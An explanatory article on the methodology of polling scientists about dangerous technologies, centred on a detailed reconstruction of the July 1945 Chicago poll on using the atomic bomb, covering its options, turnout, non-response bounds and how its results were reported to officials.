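# Polls of scientists on the use of dangerous technologies

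## What a poll of scientists measures

In polls of scientists on the use of dangerous technologies, people who build or study a technology say what they think others should do with it. The polls concern a *use decision*, which is a decision about whether, how or against whom to use a technology. For artificial intelligence (AI), this is usually a *deployment decision* about whether to release a system, to whom and with what safeguards. The best-known case is the Chicago poll of July 1945, in which 150 scientists of the atomic bomb project chose among five ways of using, demonstrating or withholding the weapon, as Daniels reported in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists* (1945). Others have since polled physicists about missile defence, life scientists about the misuse of their research, and AI researchers about military AI.

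Governments, armed forces and companies, rather than scientists, usually decide whether to use a dangerous technology. A poll gives those bodies, or the public, a measure of what scientists think. Its usefulness depends on how the organisers obtained it and what kind of question they asked.

### Polls, petitions, panels and votes

In a *poll*, or survey, the organisers ask a defined group a set of questions. Because they know whom they asked, they can count those who disagree and those who refuse to answer.

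A *petition* collects signatures, so it counts only supporters. A scientist who did not sign may have disagreed, feared for their job or never seen the text. The physicist Leo Szilard started a petition to President Truman in the same month as the Chicago poll. *The July 1945 Szilard Petition on the Atomic Bomb*, a memoir by Gest, one of the signers, traces it to meetings that scientists held in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. The signatures show that some scientists held Szilard's view strongly enough to sign, but not what share of the project's scientists held it.

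An advisory panel is smaller, and its appointed members discuss the matter and usually make a joint recommendation. Discussion can correct mistakes, but it can also let a confident or famous member sway the others. The risk researchers William Sutherland and Mark Burgman warn of this danger in the University of Cambridge's *Experts Only*.

In a binding vote, the group fixes the counting method beforehand, and the result determines the decision. Whoever reports a poll, by contrast, can choose how to summarize the answers after seeing them, and the decision-maker can ignore the result. Like votes, polls are vulnerable to strategic answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* distinguishes sincere voters, who choose the ballot that best reflects their opinion, from strategic voters, who choose the ballot most likely to bring about the outcome they want. Scientists who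 expect a poll to sway a decision have the same reason to answer strategically.

### Two meanings of "reliable"

People who ask whether a poll of scientists is reliable may be asking whether the figure matches what the group thinks, or whether the group's view deserves weight on this matter.

How accurately a poll measures scientists' opinion is separate from how useful that opinion is. Suppose every chemist in a laboratory answers a clear question about whether a war will end within the year. The result may be an exact measure of the chemists' opinion and still be of little use to a general. Or suppose ten engineers understand a faulty valve, and a manager stops three of them in a corridor and asks, in a leading way, whether it is safe. The engineers' opinion matters a great deal, but the manager has measured it poorly.

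Survey methods help with the first question, so the terms below mostly concern it.

### Who gets the questions, and who answers

The *sampling frame* is the list of people from whom the organisers draw respondents. For scientists it might be a laboratory's staff list, the membership of a learned society or the authors at a conference. People missing from the list cannot answer, and if their views differ from those of the people on it, the result is wrong however many replies come in. *Standard Definitions* (2023), the reference work of the American Association for Public Opinion Research, treats this problem, called coverage error, as one of the main sources of survey error, alongside faulty questions and non-respondents who differ from respondents in ways that matter to the survey. The frame also determines who counts as "scientists" in the report of a poll. The people who build a device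 may well hold different views from the wider discipline they come from.

The *response rate* is the share of those asked who answered. AAPOR gives six definitions, which differ in how they treat partly completed questionnaires and people who may not have belonged to the group being polled. An organiser who e-mails 1,000 scientists, gets 100 messages back as undeliverable and receives 270 answers could report 27% or 30%, depending on whether the undeliverable messages are counted.

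As AAPOR notes, a low response rate does not by itself show whether a survey contains non-response error, or how much. Non-response distorts the result when the people who don't answer hold different opinions from those who do. This is a real concern in polls about whether to use a dangerous technology. Scientists may stay silent because of secrecy rules or their employer's likely reaction, and these may deter critics more than supporters.

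### Options and wording

The *option set* is the set of answers from which respondents must choose. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* describes an experiment after the 2008 US presidential election that asked voters which one issue had mattered most to them. Of the respondents who heard a list of five issues, 58% chose the economy, compared with 35% of those who answered in their own words. Respondents who heard the list could also give an answer that was not on it, but only 8% did, compared with 43% of those who heard no list. In a poll on a use decision, a course of action that the organisers leave out will therefore attract little support, even if many respondents would have thought of it unprompted.

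The wording of an option also affects how many people choose it. In January 2002 Pew Research Center asked whether President Bush should focus on domestic or foreign policy, and 34% chose foreign policy. When Pew replaced "foreign policy" with "the war on terrorism", 52% chose that option.

A *wording effect* is a change in answers caused by a change in the question rather than in opinion. Macmillan's textbook page *It Depends How You Ask* describes the classic case, which Rugg published in 1941. He asked some people whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and others whether it should forbid them. Not allowing the speeches ought to mean the same as forbidding them, but far more people chose not to allow them than chose to forbid them. *Experiments in Question Wording, Form, and Context in Attitude Surveys, 1971-1980* (Schuman and Presser, 2006), a standard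 resource on the subject, contains data from over 200 such experiments in 34 surveys.

A poll from January 2003, two months before the invasion of Iraq, is closer to a decision about using weapons. Pew Research Center found 68% of Americans in favour of military action to end Saddam Hussein's rule and 25% against. When Pew added to the question that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, support fell to 43% and opposition rose to 48%. This may be more than a wording effect, since the second question describes a war with heavier US casualties. Still, any question about using a weapon has to mention some consequences and leave out others, and there is no neutral list.

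Earlier questions can shift answers as well. In a December 2008 poll, 88% of respondents who had just rated President Bush's performance were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 78% of those who had not. Pollsters usually detect such effects by splitting the sample at random and giving each half a different version of the questionnaire. The halves differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the questionnaire.

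### Adding up the answers

An *aggregation rule* is a method for combining individual answers into one figure. Different rules can produce different results from the same poll answers. These rules are part of social choice theory, which List, in *Social Choice Theory*, describes as the study of collective decision procedures.

In a hypothetical poll, one hundred scientists who have developed a new weapon say what their government should do with it. The options are ordered from the least restricted use to no use.

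| Option | Number choosing it |
|---|---|
| A. Use it without restriction | 40 |
| B. Use it only after a public warning | 25 |
| C. Do not use it | 35 |

Under *plurality*, the most popular answer wins. That answer is A, so a newspaper could report that unrestricted use is the scientists' first choice. The *median option* is the one chosen by the middle respondent when all respondents are ordered from one extreme to the other. Here the 50th and 51st respondents both chose B, so the newspaper could equally report that the middle scientist wants a warning first. A third method is to add categories together. B and C add up to 60% against unrestricted use, while A and B add up to 65% in favour of using the weapon in some way. One poll can produce these two opposite-sounding majorities because both include the 25 people who chose B.

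Each of these statements is true, and the reporter's choice among them determines the *headline figure*, the single number by which people know a poll.

When there are more than two options, the plurality winner can be the option that most voters like least. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates, in which the plurality winner is the first choice of 8 voters and the last choice of the other 13. In the invented poll, B has the fewest first choices but may be the option that a majority prefers to each of the others. If the scientists who chose C would rather have a warning than unrestricted use, B beats A by 60 to 40 in a straight contest. If those who chose A would rather have a warning than no use, B beats C by 65 to 35. Nobody can confirm this from the answers, because the organisers asked only for a first choice.

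When respondents answer with a number, such as a probability, pollsters usually summarize the answers with either the mean or the median. If nine people put the chance of an accident at 1% and a tenth person puts it at 91%, the median is 1% and the mean is 10%.

### Allowing for the people who did not answer

Suppose the organisers of the invented poll had sent the question to all 125 scientists at the laboratory, and 25 had not replied. The response rate would be 80%, which is higher than most polls achieve. How much could the 25 missing replies change the result?

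*Non-response bounds* are the lowest and highest values a result could take if all non-respondents had answered one way or the other. Of the 100 who replied, 60 opposed unrestricted use. If none of the other 25 opposes it, the share in the whole laboratory is 60 out of 125, or 48%. If all of them do, it is 85 out of 125, or 68%. The general rule is short. Let *m* be the share of respondents who gave a certain answer and *r* the response rate. Then the share in the whole group lies between

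*m* × *r* and *m* × *r* + (1 − *r*).

The gap between the two bounds is 1 − *r*, the share who did not answer. Dominitz and Manski (2024) stress in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* that a larger sample does not narrow it. A laboratory ten times the size with the same response rate would have the same 20-point gap.

In the example, the majority against unrestricted use is no longer certain. The other headlines are even less certain. Depending on the missing answers, any of the three options could come first, and the median option could be A or B, but not C. If the organisers have to give a single figure, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the bounds, here 58%, because it minimises the largest possible error. The true value is at most 10 points from 58%, but could be 12 points from the 60% that pollsters would ordinarily report.

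The "margin of error" printed with most polls covers only the chance variation that comes from picking a sample. Dominitz and Manski discuss a July 2024 national poll by the *New York Times* and Siena College with a published margin of 2.8 percentage points. The pollsters had called more than 113,000 voters to reach 1,532 respondents, a response rate of about 1.4%. If nothing is known about the people who did not respond, support for either candidate could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 100%.

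The bounds are this wide because they allow for the possibility that non-respondents all think alike, which hardly ever happens. Pollsters therefore often weight their data, for instance by counting each chemist's answer more heavily if chemists replied less often than physicists. This works only if the chemists who replied think like those who did not, and a critic can fairly ask for evidence of that. Partial knowledge about the non-respondents can also narrow the bounds. If the organisers of the invented poll had good grounds to believe that at least 5 and at most 20 of the missing 25 oppose unrestricted use, the bounds would shrink to 52% and 64%, so even the lower bound would be a majority.

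### Judgements of fact and preferences

Even when a poll accurately reports scientists' opinion, how much weight that opinion deserves depends largely on the question. Whether a technology will work is a factual question, so events can prove the scientists' answer right or wrong. No test could settle whether the government should use it, because the answer expresses a preference among courses of action.

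Technical expertise bears more directly on factual questions about a technology than on what to do about it. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, Morgan defines expert elicitation, the formal method of questioning specialists, as seeking reasoned judgements about an uncertain quantity or process within the expert's own domain. Burgman says in the University of Cambridge article that experts who advise on what to do assume that the decision-makers share their values and objectives. He thinks experts should only provide and assess evidence.

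The two kinds of question are hard to separate in practice because decisions always involve both facts and values, as Dietz (2013) argues in *Bringing values and deliberation to science communication*. A scientist who chooses option B in the invented poll, use after a public warning, probably believes that the weapon will go off as designed, which is a matter of physics or engineering. They may also believe that the enemy will take the warning seriously, a factual matter on which a diplomat or a historian may know more. They have also judged how much risk to their own country's soldiers is acceptable to spare civilians on the other side, and training in physics does not help much with that. The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* that an elite governing as "guardians" in place of a democratic public would need moral knowledge of the public good and the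 will to pursue it, as well as technical skill.

Even on factual questions, a scientist's standing does not guarantee good judgement. Sutherland and Burgman report in the University of Cambridge article that highly regarded experts routinely judge no better than novices. They think that only a test of judgement, not qualifications or experience, can separate good experts from poor ones. For the first use of a new technology, there may be no past cases to test them on. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, a paper that Morgan's talk drew on, acknowledges that on some topics no experts have the knowledge to make informed predictions.

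Scientists' preferences still have some value. The people who build a technology often learn of its hazards first, and a government or company that needs their continued work has a practical reason to know whether they object. But their careers or reputations may also depend on the outcome, which can bias their answers in either direction. Organisers can deal with part of the difficulty by asking about facts and preferences separately. If scientists who favour using a weapon and those who oppose it give the same odds that a warning would succeed, they probably disagree about values or about some other factual question the organisers have not yet asked.

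## How the Chicago poll of July 1945 was taken

By 1944 the scientists of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, part of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the atomic bomb, had largely solved their technical problems and had time to argue about the weapon. Byers (2002), in *Physicists and the 1945 Decision to Drop the Bomb*, contrasts them with the staff of Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that assembled the bombs, who worked under time pressure and seldom asked whether they should go on. The Army ordered the Chicago scientists to meet only in twos and threes. The younger ones organised seminars anyway, at first unaware that senior colleagues were discussing the same questions.

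### The Franck Report and the Scientific Panel

In Washington, a separate group led by the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, was advising President Truman on atomic energy. This group, the Interim Committee, agreed on 1 June 1945 that the United States should use the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning. It is unclear whether the Chicago scientists knew this. According to the Nuclear Museum, the physicist Arthur Compton, who was in charge of the Metallurgical Laboratory, reported the decision there. Byers thinks Compton told senior staff that the committee existed, but not what it would recommend. The scientists then wrote to offer the committee suggestions, which fits Byers's version slightly better because they probably thought the decision was still open.

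Their suggestions became known as the Franck Report, after James Franck, the Nobel prize-winning physicist who chaired the seven-member group. Szilard was a member, and Eugene Rabinowitch did most of the writing. The report, dated 11 June, advised against an early, unannounced attack on Japan. The group argued that it would lose the United States public support around the world, start an arms race and make an international agreement on atomic weapons harder to reach. They proposed revealing the bomb first by demonstrating it in an uninhabited area. They also doubted that the first bombs would do much to hasten surrender, because conventional raids had already burnt down many Japanese cities.

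In *False Dissenters*, the historian Kirstein (2001) disagrees with the many later writers who describe the Franck Report as a flat rejection of the bomb. Franck's group wrote that the United States might still use the weapon against Japan if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. Two of the options in the July poll resemble this plan, with a demonstration first and military use later, but they leave out the requirement for approval.

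Franck took the report to Washington on 12 June, where one of Stimson's aides falsely told him that Stimson was out of town. In a covering note, Compton complained that the group had not mentioned that using the bomb would probably save lives, or that without its use the world would have no adequate warning of what another war would be like.

The reply came from the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel of Compton, Ernest Lawrence, Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi. In *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported on 16 June that some of their fellow scientists wanted a purely technical demonstration, while others wanted "the military application best designed to induce surrender". The panel leaned towards the second group. Its members could think of no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to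 direct military use". They added that they had no special competence in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised.

The panel did not say how many scientists held each view. The Chicago poll, taken about a month later, measured this at one laboratory. Options 1 and 4 in the poll were the two positions the panel had described.

### Szilard's petition

Szilard meanwhile turned to a petition. In the first version, *Leo Szilard's Petition to the President*, dated 3 July, he asked Truman to rule out atomic bombs "in the present phase of the war". Fifty-nine people in Chicago signed it. In *Szilard petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*, which he sent with copies of the petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, Szilard conceded that the chance of influencing events might be small, but he thought it important that many scientists go on record against the bomb's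 use on moral grounds.

Szilard then rewrote his petition to win more support. The final version, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (1945), is dated 17 July. It asked Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published in detail the terms it would impose on Japan, and Japan had refused to surrender knowing those terms. Even then, it asked him to weigh the moral responsibilities before deciding.

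Seventy people in Chicago signed the petition, including Szilard. Other totals circulate because the signers used nine separate copies. Kirstein found that Szilard usually reported 67 and that one collection gives 155, but the list in the National Archives has 70 names. The signers included junior chemists, a technician, the director of the biology division and one of the laboratory's assistant directors.

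All the signers gave their names, in a project whose military head, General Leslie Groves, distrusted the organiser, Szilard. *Groves Seeks Evidence, July 4, 1945* reproduces a letter in which Groves asked a British contact to help examine Szilard's record on security. Officials later listed the signers and marked each as "important" or "not important", though Kirstein found no evidence of a purge.

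At Oak Ridge, the chemist George Parker and a colleague, D. S. Ballantine, wrote a counterpetition accusing Szilard of endangering the project's security. Since a petition collects only supporters' signatures, neither Szilard's nor theirs showed how opinion was divided.

### Who ordered the poll

Compton asked Daniels, who ran the Chicago laboratory under him, to take the poll. Daniels opened his memo on the results by saying that he had followed the suggestion in Compton's letter AC-2757. The history blog of the bookseller JF Ptak Science Books also says that Compton asked for the poll.

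*On July 4, 1945*, an article on Antiwar.com, says instead that Groves commissioned the poll. It cites no document for this, and it puts support for "a demonstration shot only" at over 80%, although only 16 of the 150 voters chose a demonstration without later military use. Daniels's memo is much better evidence, because he was reporting to Compton, who had given him the task. Groves may have prompted Compton to ask, but nothing in the memo suggests that he did.

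Compton probably wrote the questions too. Daniels says that he copied excerpts from Compton's letter and asked others to show "the questions" to their staff, so the questions seem to have been in the letter. By then Compton had criticised the Franck Report and put his name to the Scientific Panel's advice. His known position is a reason to read the options closely, though it does not prove that he slanted the poll.

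### How Daniels took the vote

Daniels marked the excerpts "Secret" and delivered them in person to eight section chiefs. He asked the chiefs to show the questions individually to "some of the members of their group". Each person read the questions, wrote down the number of the option closest to his choice, and put it in an envelope. Everyone voted on the same afternoon. The ballots went back to Daniels, and the chiefs returned the excerpts, which were then destroyed.

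Some of this was good practice. The voters wrote down a number and, as far as the memo shows, no name, so they risked less than the scientists who signed Szilard's petition. They read the questions separately and voted within a few hours, so no one had much time to canvass them. But the section chiefs knew whom they had asked, so the protection was incomplete.

The poll's weak point was the selection of voters, which Daniels left to the chiefs without recording any rule for them to follow. A chief could have asked his most senior people, those he trusted with secrets, or whoever was in the building that afternoon. Szilard, by contrast, had asked the recipients of his petition to give "every member of your group an opportunity for signing". Daniels also gave no breakdown of the votes by section, so readers cannot check whether a few large or unusual sections dominated the result.

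He left out two units, the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, without giving a reason. At least one signer of Szilard's petition, the physicist David Hill, worked at Argonne and so presumably had no vote.

According to Daniels, about two thirds of the remaining "academic personnel" voted. If 150 people were two thirds of the group, it had about 225 members. JF Ptak Science Books gives a different figure, 150 answers from about 250 people, or 60%. Foreign Policy In Focus' *If They'd Listened to the Scientists We Might Not Need to Observe Hiroshima Day* also gives 250, but it mentions the Ptak blog as a place where the poll was posted, so it probably isn't independent confirmation. The larger figure may include people in the units that Daniels left out.

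The third who did not vote included everyone the chiefs never approached and anyone who saw the questions but declined to answer. Daniels did not count the two groups separately, so nobody knows how many people refused, and neither percentage is a response rate.

The poll also covered only Chicago. Nobody asked the staff at Los Alamos the same questions. They may well have answered differently, because they had less time to think about the bomb's consequences and a more direct part in making it.

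### What the voters knew

Choosing among the options required judging whether a demonstration would persuade Japan to surrender, and how many American soldiers would die if it failed. *La controversia sobre la bomba atomica*, a Spanish translation of a 1963 *Look* magazine article by the journalists Knebel and Bailey, describes the estimates that reached Truman. At a White House meeting on 18 June, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, expected 31,000 casualties in the first month of an invasion. Stimson foresaw up to a million American casualties if Japan fought to the end.

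Byers cites the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the official study of the air war, as reporting that some commanders were more hopeful in early June and thought blockade and bombing could force a surrender without an invasion.

Daniels mentions no briefing on any of this. The voters had the excerpts from Compton's letter and what they had picked up from newspapers, rumour and colleagues. They knew a great deal about what the bomb might do to a city, but probably much less about what would make the Japanese government surrender. Even the Scientific Panel, whose members had met Stimson's committee, had disclaimed expertise on military and political questions, and the laboratory's ordinary staff were further from the decision.

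### Before or after the first test

Whether the voters knew the bomb worked depends on the date of the poll. The first test explosion, code-named Trinity, took place in New Mexico on Monday 16 July. The online transcription of Daniels's memo gives the date of the vote as "Thursday afternoon, July 18", but 18 July 1945 was a Wednesday, so either the weekday or the number is wrong.

The nearest Thursdays are 12 and 19 July. The poll cannot have been taken after 25 July, because Gest quotes a letter of that date in which Colonel Kenneth Nichols of the Manhattan Project gave Groves some of the results. Compton and Daniels published the poll in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in February 1948, but their title, "A Poll of Scientists at Chicago, July 1945", gives only the month. The *Bulletin* reprinted it in 1958, the same year it published a long article on the scientists' debate by Alice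 Kimball Smith, its former assistant editor.

Thursday 12 July is the most likely date. A typist or transcriber can easily turn a 12 into an 18, but someone describing the vote soon afterwards is less likely to forget the day of the week. JF Ptak Science Books also places the poll before Trinity, though without giving evidence. The question refers to new weapons "that may develop", which also fits a date before the test, but Compton could have chosen those words for secrecy.

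If the vote was on 12 July, the scientists were recommending how to use a weapon that nobody had yet seen explode, and they had to allow for the chance that a demonstration in front of Japanese observers would fail. The poll would also fall between the two main versions of Szilard's petition, five days before the final one.

### The options and the votes

The poll asked voters which of five procedures came closest to their own view of how "any new weapons that may develop should be used" against Japan. The memo lists the options but not this question, which Foreign Policy In Focus reproduces. The options, slightly shortened, and their votes are below.

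| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use the weapon in the way that is militarily most effective in bringing about prompt Japanese surrender at minimum human cost to US armed forces | 23 | 15% |
| 2. Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a renewed opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon | 69 | 46% |
| 3. Give an experimental demonstration in the United States with representatives of Japan present, then a new opportunity for surrender before full use of the weapon | 39 | 26% |
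| 4. Withhold military use of the weapons, but demonstrate their effectiveness in a public experiment | 16 | 11% |
| 5. Keep all development of the new weapons as secret as possible, and do not use them in this war | 3 | 2% |
| Total | 150 | 100% |

The question was how the weapons "should be used", although options 4 and 5 meant not using them against Japan. A voter who took the wording literally would have assumed from the start that the weapons would be used in some way.

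Only option 1 stated its benefits: a prompt surrender and few American losses. None of the options mentioned a city or Japanese civilians. If the wording had any effect, it probably helped option 1, which makes its 15% more striking. But option 1 left the method to military judgement, so even a voter who expected the generals to begin with a warning or a demonstration could have chosen it.

### What was a "military demonstration"?

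Option 2 attracted the most votes, but its meaning is the least certain because its wording does not specify whether the bomb would explode over people. Kirstein notes that participants in the debate used "demonstration" in several senses. A "technical" or "test" demonstration meant an explosion away from people, intended to make Japan surrender or to win international support for a later attack. A "military demonstration" could mean a limited attack on a military target with few civilian deaths, but the phrase was often a euphemism for bombing a full range of military and civilian targets. So one voter for option 2 may have pictured an explosion over empty land in Japan, another the destruction of a naval base, and a third an attack on a city with war factories.

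According to Knebel and Bailey, officials who favoured the bomb quickly took the phrase to mean an attack without warning. Many who had voted in the poll later insisted they had meant the opposite. They said the words "before full use" clearly implied a first explosion that would not kill large numbers of people.

Both sides had reasons to prefer their own reading. The officials already had plans for an attack, and the scientists, speaking after Hiroshima, may not have wanted to be counted among those who had approved it. The poll's wording gives each side some support. Options 3 and 4 offer an "experimental" demonstration, which suggests that a "military" one would be different and involve a real target. But if "full use" comes only afterwards, the demonstration must be something less. A strike on a military target with few civilians nearby fits the wording best, though the wording cannot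 show what 69 people had in mind.

In June, Compton had told the government that he saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use. In July, in the letter he sent with the poll results, he wrote that he too preferred option 2, the most popular choice. Unless he had changed his mind, this suggests that he expected option 2 to involve a real target rather than a harmless display.

On the loosest reading, the United States carried out option 2. It bombed Hiroshima on 6 August, and Japan had three days to surrender before the second bomb fell on Nagasaki. Many of those who chose option 2 would surely have denied that this was what they wanted. The organisers could have prevented the dispute by adding a few words about the target.

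### Choices that voters could not make separately

Options 2 and 3 each combined a demonstration with a commitment to "full use" if Japan still refused to surrender. Neither suited a scientist who wanted a demonstration but wished to leave the next step open, perhaps until the Japanese had replied. Option 4 didn't suit such a scientist either, because it ruled out military use whatever Japan did.

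The writer at Foreign Policy In Focus noted after option 4 that he was not sure how it differed from options 2 and 3. Some of the voters in 1945 may have been unsure too, and they could not keep the sheet to study it.

Option 5 also combined two separate matters, a refusal to use the bomb in the war and the greatest possible secrecy. A scientist who opposed both military use and a public demonstration, but wanted the government to tell the world that the weapon existed, had no option that matched this view.

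The poll omitted several proposals already in circulation. No option offered a specific warning about the bomb without a demonstration. In a petition of 13 July, eighteen scientists at Oak Ridge asked for "convincing warnings" and for the Allies to share responsibility for any use of the bomb. Voters also could not choose to use the bomb only if the United Nations approved, a condition Franck's group had suggested.

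The poll's most serious omission was the demand in Szilard's final petition that the United States publish its surrender terms before using the bomb. Compton could have known about this idea before the final version. Kirstein finds that Szilard's first version also made any later use of the bomb depend on Japan's response to announced terms. Kirstein also notes that neither version proposed a demonstration.

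A signer who voted in the poll therefore had to distort his position. Options 2 and 3 called for a demonstration that the petition had not requested, followed by full use whether or not the United States had published its terms. The petition did not rule out military use after Japan had rejected published terms, but options 4 and 5 did. Szilard thought the emphasis on a demonstration was misplaced. In a 1960 interview that Byers quotes, he said that forcing an end to the war by threatening violence was "in a sense" as immoral as using it, and that neither would have been necessary if the United States had been willing to negotiate. Seventy people in Chicago signed his petition and 150 voted in Daniels's poll, but nobody recorded how many did both or which option the signers chose.

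## How the Chicago votes were counted and reported

Daniels's memo to Compton gave the votes for each of the five options (23, 69, 39, 16 and 3) and their percentages. He did not add any options together or summarise what the scientists wanted. No option had a majority, so anyone who wanted to say what "the scientists" favoured had to combine options, and different combinations gave very different impressions.

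### Two large majorities

Options 1, 2 and 3 allowed the bomb's military use against Japan, at once or after a demonstration. Together they received 131 of the 150 votes, or 87%. Options 2, 3 and 4 called for a demonstration, either before military use or instead of it, and received 124 votes, or 83%. Quoting only one of these figures makes the Chicago scientists look like either supporters (87%) or opponents (83%) of the bombing of Hiroshima.

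The 87% and 83% figures are compatible because both include the 108 voters (72%) who chose option 2 or option 3. Both options meant a demonstration, then a new chance for Japan to surrender, then full use of the weapon if Japan refused. The 87% figure also includes the 23 voters for option 1, while the 83% figure includes the 16 voters for option 4 instead.

It is fair to report that 87% *accepted* military use at some point, but *favoured* would overstate the result, because someone who chose option 2 or 3 may have hoped that the demonstration would make full use unnecessary.

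Writers who want to stress the scientists' reluctance often quote the 15% who chose option 1, the most militarily effective use. That figure is also correct, but Daniels recorded only one choice per person, so nobody knows how many of the other 85% would have accepted option 1 as second best. Nineteen voters, or 13%, chose option 4 or 5, which ruled out military use in the war.

Participants later disputed what "military demonstration" meant in option 2, and none of these sums settles the question. If it meant bombing a real target, 92 voters (61%), those for options 1 and 2, wanted the first bomb to hit one, and only the 55 voters (37%) for options 3 and 4 clearly wanted a harmless explosion first. If it meant a display that would kill few people or none, 83% of voters, those for options 2, 3 and 4, wanted to start with such a display.

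### The middle voter

The options run roughly from the most military use to the least, so the votes have a median. The running totals from option 1 are 23, 92, 131, 147 and 150. The two middle voters, the 75th and 76th, both chose option 2, which was also the most popular answer.

Option 2 would probably also have beaten each of the other options in a straight vote. This assumes that each voter preferred options nearer to their own choice on the scale. Everyone who chose options 3, 4 or 5 would then have preferred option 2 to option 1, and option 2 would have won by 127 votes to 23. Against option 3, it would have had the support of the 23 voters for option 1 and won by 92 to 58. Against option 4 or 5, it would have had at least those 92 votes.

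This holds only if all the voters saw the options as points on a single line, and some may not have. Option 5 combined non-use with secrecy, so a man who chose it mainly for the secrecy might have disliked option 4, a public experiment, more than options further away on that line. Some voters for option 1 may have thought a demonstration in Japan riskier than one in the United States. The historian Louis Morton writes in a study for the U.S. Army (1957) that James Byrnes, Truman's representative on the Interim Committee, feared, for example, that the Japanese would respond to a warning by moving American prisoners of war to the target area.

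The result holds even if the assumption is wrong for some voters. Option 3 would have tied with option 2 only if 17 of the 23 voters for option 1 preferred a demonstration in the United States to one in Japan. Option 1 would have tied with option 2 only if 52 of the 58 people who chose options 3, 4 or 5 preferred option 1. Neither is likely. Option 2 is therefore the best single summary of the 150 votes, although its meaning is the least certain of the five.

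### What the missing third could change

Daniels's estimate of the turnout implies that about 75 of some 225 eligible staff did not vote. The table gives the non-response bounds for the main results. The last column repeats the calculation for 250 people, the larger figure some writers give.

| Result | Share of voters | Range if 225 were eligible | Range if 250 were eligible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted military use at some point (options 1–3) | 87% | 58–92% | 52–92% |
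| Wanted a demonstration first or instead (options 2–4) | 83% | 55–88% | 49.6–90% |
| Wanted a demonstration, then full use if Japan refused (options 2 and 3) | 72% | 48–81% | 43–83% |
| Wanted the militarily most effective use (option 1) | 15% | 10–44% | 9–49% |

If the staff numbered 225, both large majorities would hold even in the worst case. If every scientist who did not vote had rejected military use, 58% of the staff would still have accepted it, and if all of them had opposed a demonstration, 55% would still have wanted one. With a staff of 250, the same worst case would leave 124 people in favor of a demonstration, just short of a majority. But then only 60% of the staff would have voted, and Daniels would have had to round generously to call that "approximately 2/3".

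The 72% is less secure, since it could fall to 48%. The 15% would have been 44%, nearly three times the reported figure, if all the missing scientists had chosen option 1. The 75 missing scientists are unlikely to have all held a view that few of the voters shared. But the section chiefs chose whom to ask, so the voters were not a random sample, and Daniels could not have known that "only 15% of the scientists" held that view.

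Option 2 came first, but any of the other four options could have beaten it if all the missing scientists had backed that option. Even option 5 would have had 78 votes to option 2's 69. However the missing scientists had voted, the median could only have been option 2 or option 3.

These ranges do not cover people outside the sections polled. They never saw the question, and the 150 ballots cannot show what they thought. The people left out include the staff of the Argonne Laboratory and the Patent Division, and everyone at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. They may also include Chicago staff whom Daniels did not count as "academic personnel", such as the technician who signed Szilard's petition.

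### What Compton and Nichols told the Army

Compton wrote to Colonel Nichols, Groves's deputy, on 24 July 1945. According to the bookseller Ptak (2008), officials in Washington had asked for Compton's own opinion the day before, and he answered, "My vote is with the majority." Compton thought the bomb should be used, but "no more drastically than needed to bring surrender". Ptak credits the quotation to Morton, but Morton's account of the poll does not contain it, so the exact words are less certain than those in the archival letters. They may come from *Atomic Quest*, Compton's 1956 memoir, which reprints the poll.

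If Compton did write this, it is unclear which majority he meant. Option 2, which he preferred, got 46% of the votes, short of a majority. But 72% wanted a demonstration and then full use if necessary, and 87% accepted military use at some point. His remark that the bomb should be used fits both of these groups. An official who read the letter without the table could easily have thought that most of the scientists supported whatever the Army was planning.

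In his letter, Compton also told Nichols that Szilard had failed in "seeking signatures requesting no use of the new weapons in this war", according to Kirstein, who worked from the archives. Kirstein objects that Szilard's first petition never asked for an unconditional ban. Compton misdescribed the petition, but he was probably right that few people in Chicago wanted to rule out the bomb for the whole war, since only 19 of the 150 voters in the poll chose an option without military use.

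Nichols went further, writing to Groves on 25 July that "the more informed individuals" in Chicago had refused to sign Szilard's first version because they supported "the present plans for use of the weapon". Those plans were for an early attack without warning. Option 1, the closest match, had 23 votes. The 69 votes for option 2 could be added if its "military demonstration" meant an attack on a real target, but those voters also wanted Japan to have another chance to surrender before full use. Nichols also could not have learned from the ballots what "more informed" people thought, because Daniels did not record how much each voter knew.

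Compton's covering note to the Franck Report may explain how both men could describe the vote as they did. In it he used the phrase "military demonstration", and the historian Alex Wellerstein, on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, thinks he meant dropping the bomb on a city. If Compton still meant this in July, he could have backed both option 2 and the existing plan. The scientists who voted for option 2 had no way of knowing that he read it this way.

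### How far the results travelled

A military police courier took the papers from Nichols to Groves. According to Kirstein, they included ten petitions and letters from Chicago and Oak Ridge, among them the counterpetition that attacked Szilard. Groves kept them for about a week, then sent them to Stimson's office on 1 August, after Stimson had come back from the Potsdam Conference of Allied leaders.

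Kirstein's account of the journey concerns the petitions and letters, so it does not quite prove that the poll went with them. Atomic Archive's *Unexpected Opposition*, a short web history, says that Groves held both the poll and the petition until 1 August. Compton's letter to Nichols and Szilard's final petition are also in the same folder of the Harrison-Bundy files, named partly after George Harrison, a consultant to Stimson. This suggests that they travelled together, but the folder also holds papers from 1946 and 1947, so it does not show when each document arrived. Still, the poll results probably reached Stimson's office in the first days of August, less than a week before the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August.

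Compton and Daniels wrote in 1948 that the documents "were transmitted to the White House", but R. Gordon Arneson, the Interim Committee's recording secretary, said that Truman never saw them. According to government notes that Kirstein attributes to Arneson, "no useful purpose would be served" by sending them on, especially as the President was abroad. The notes do not record who decided not to send them.

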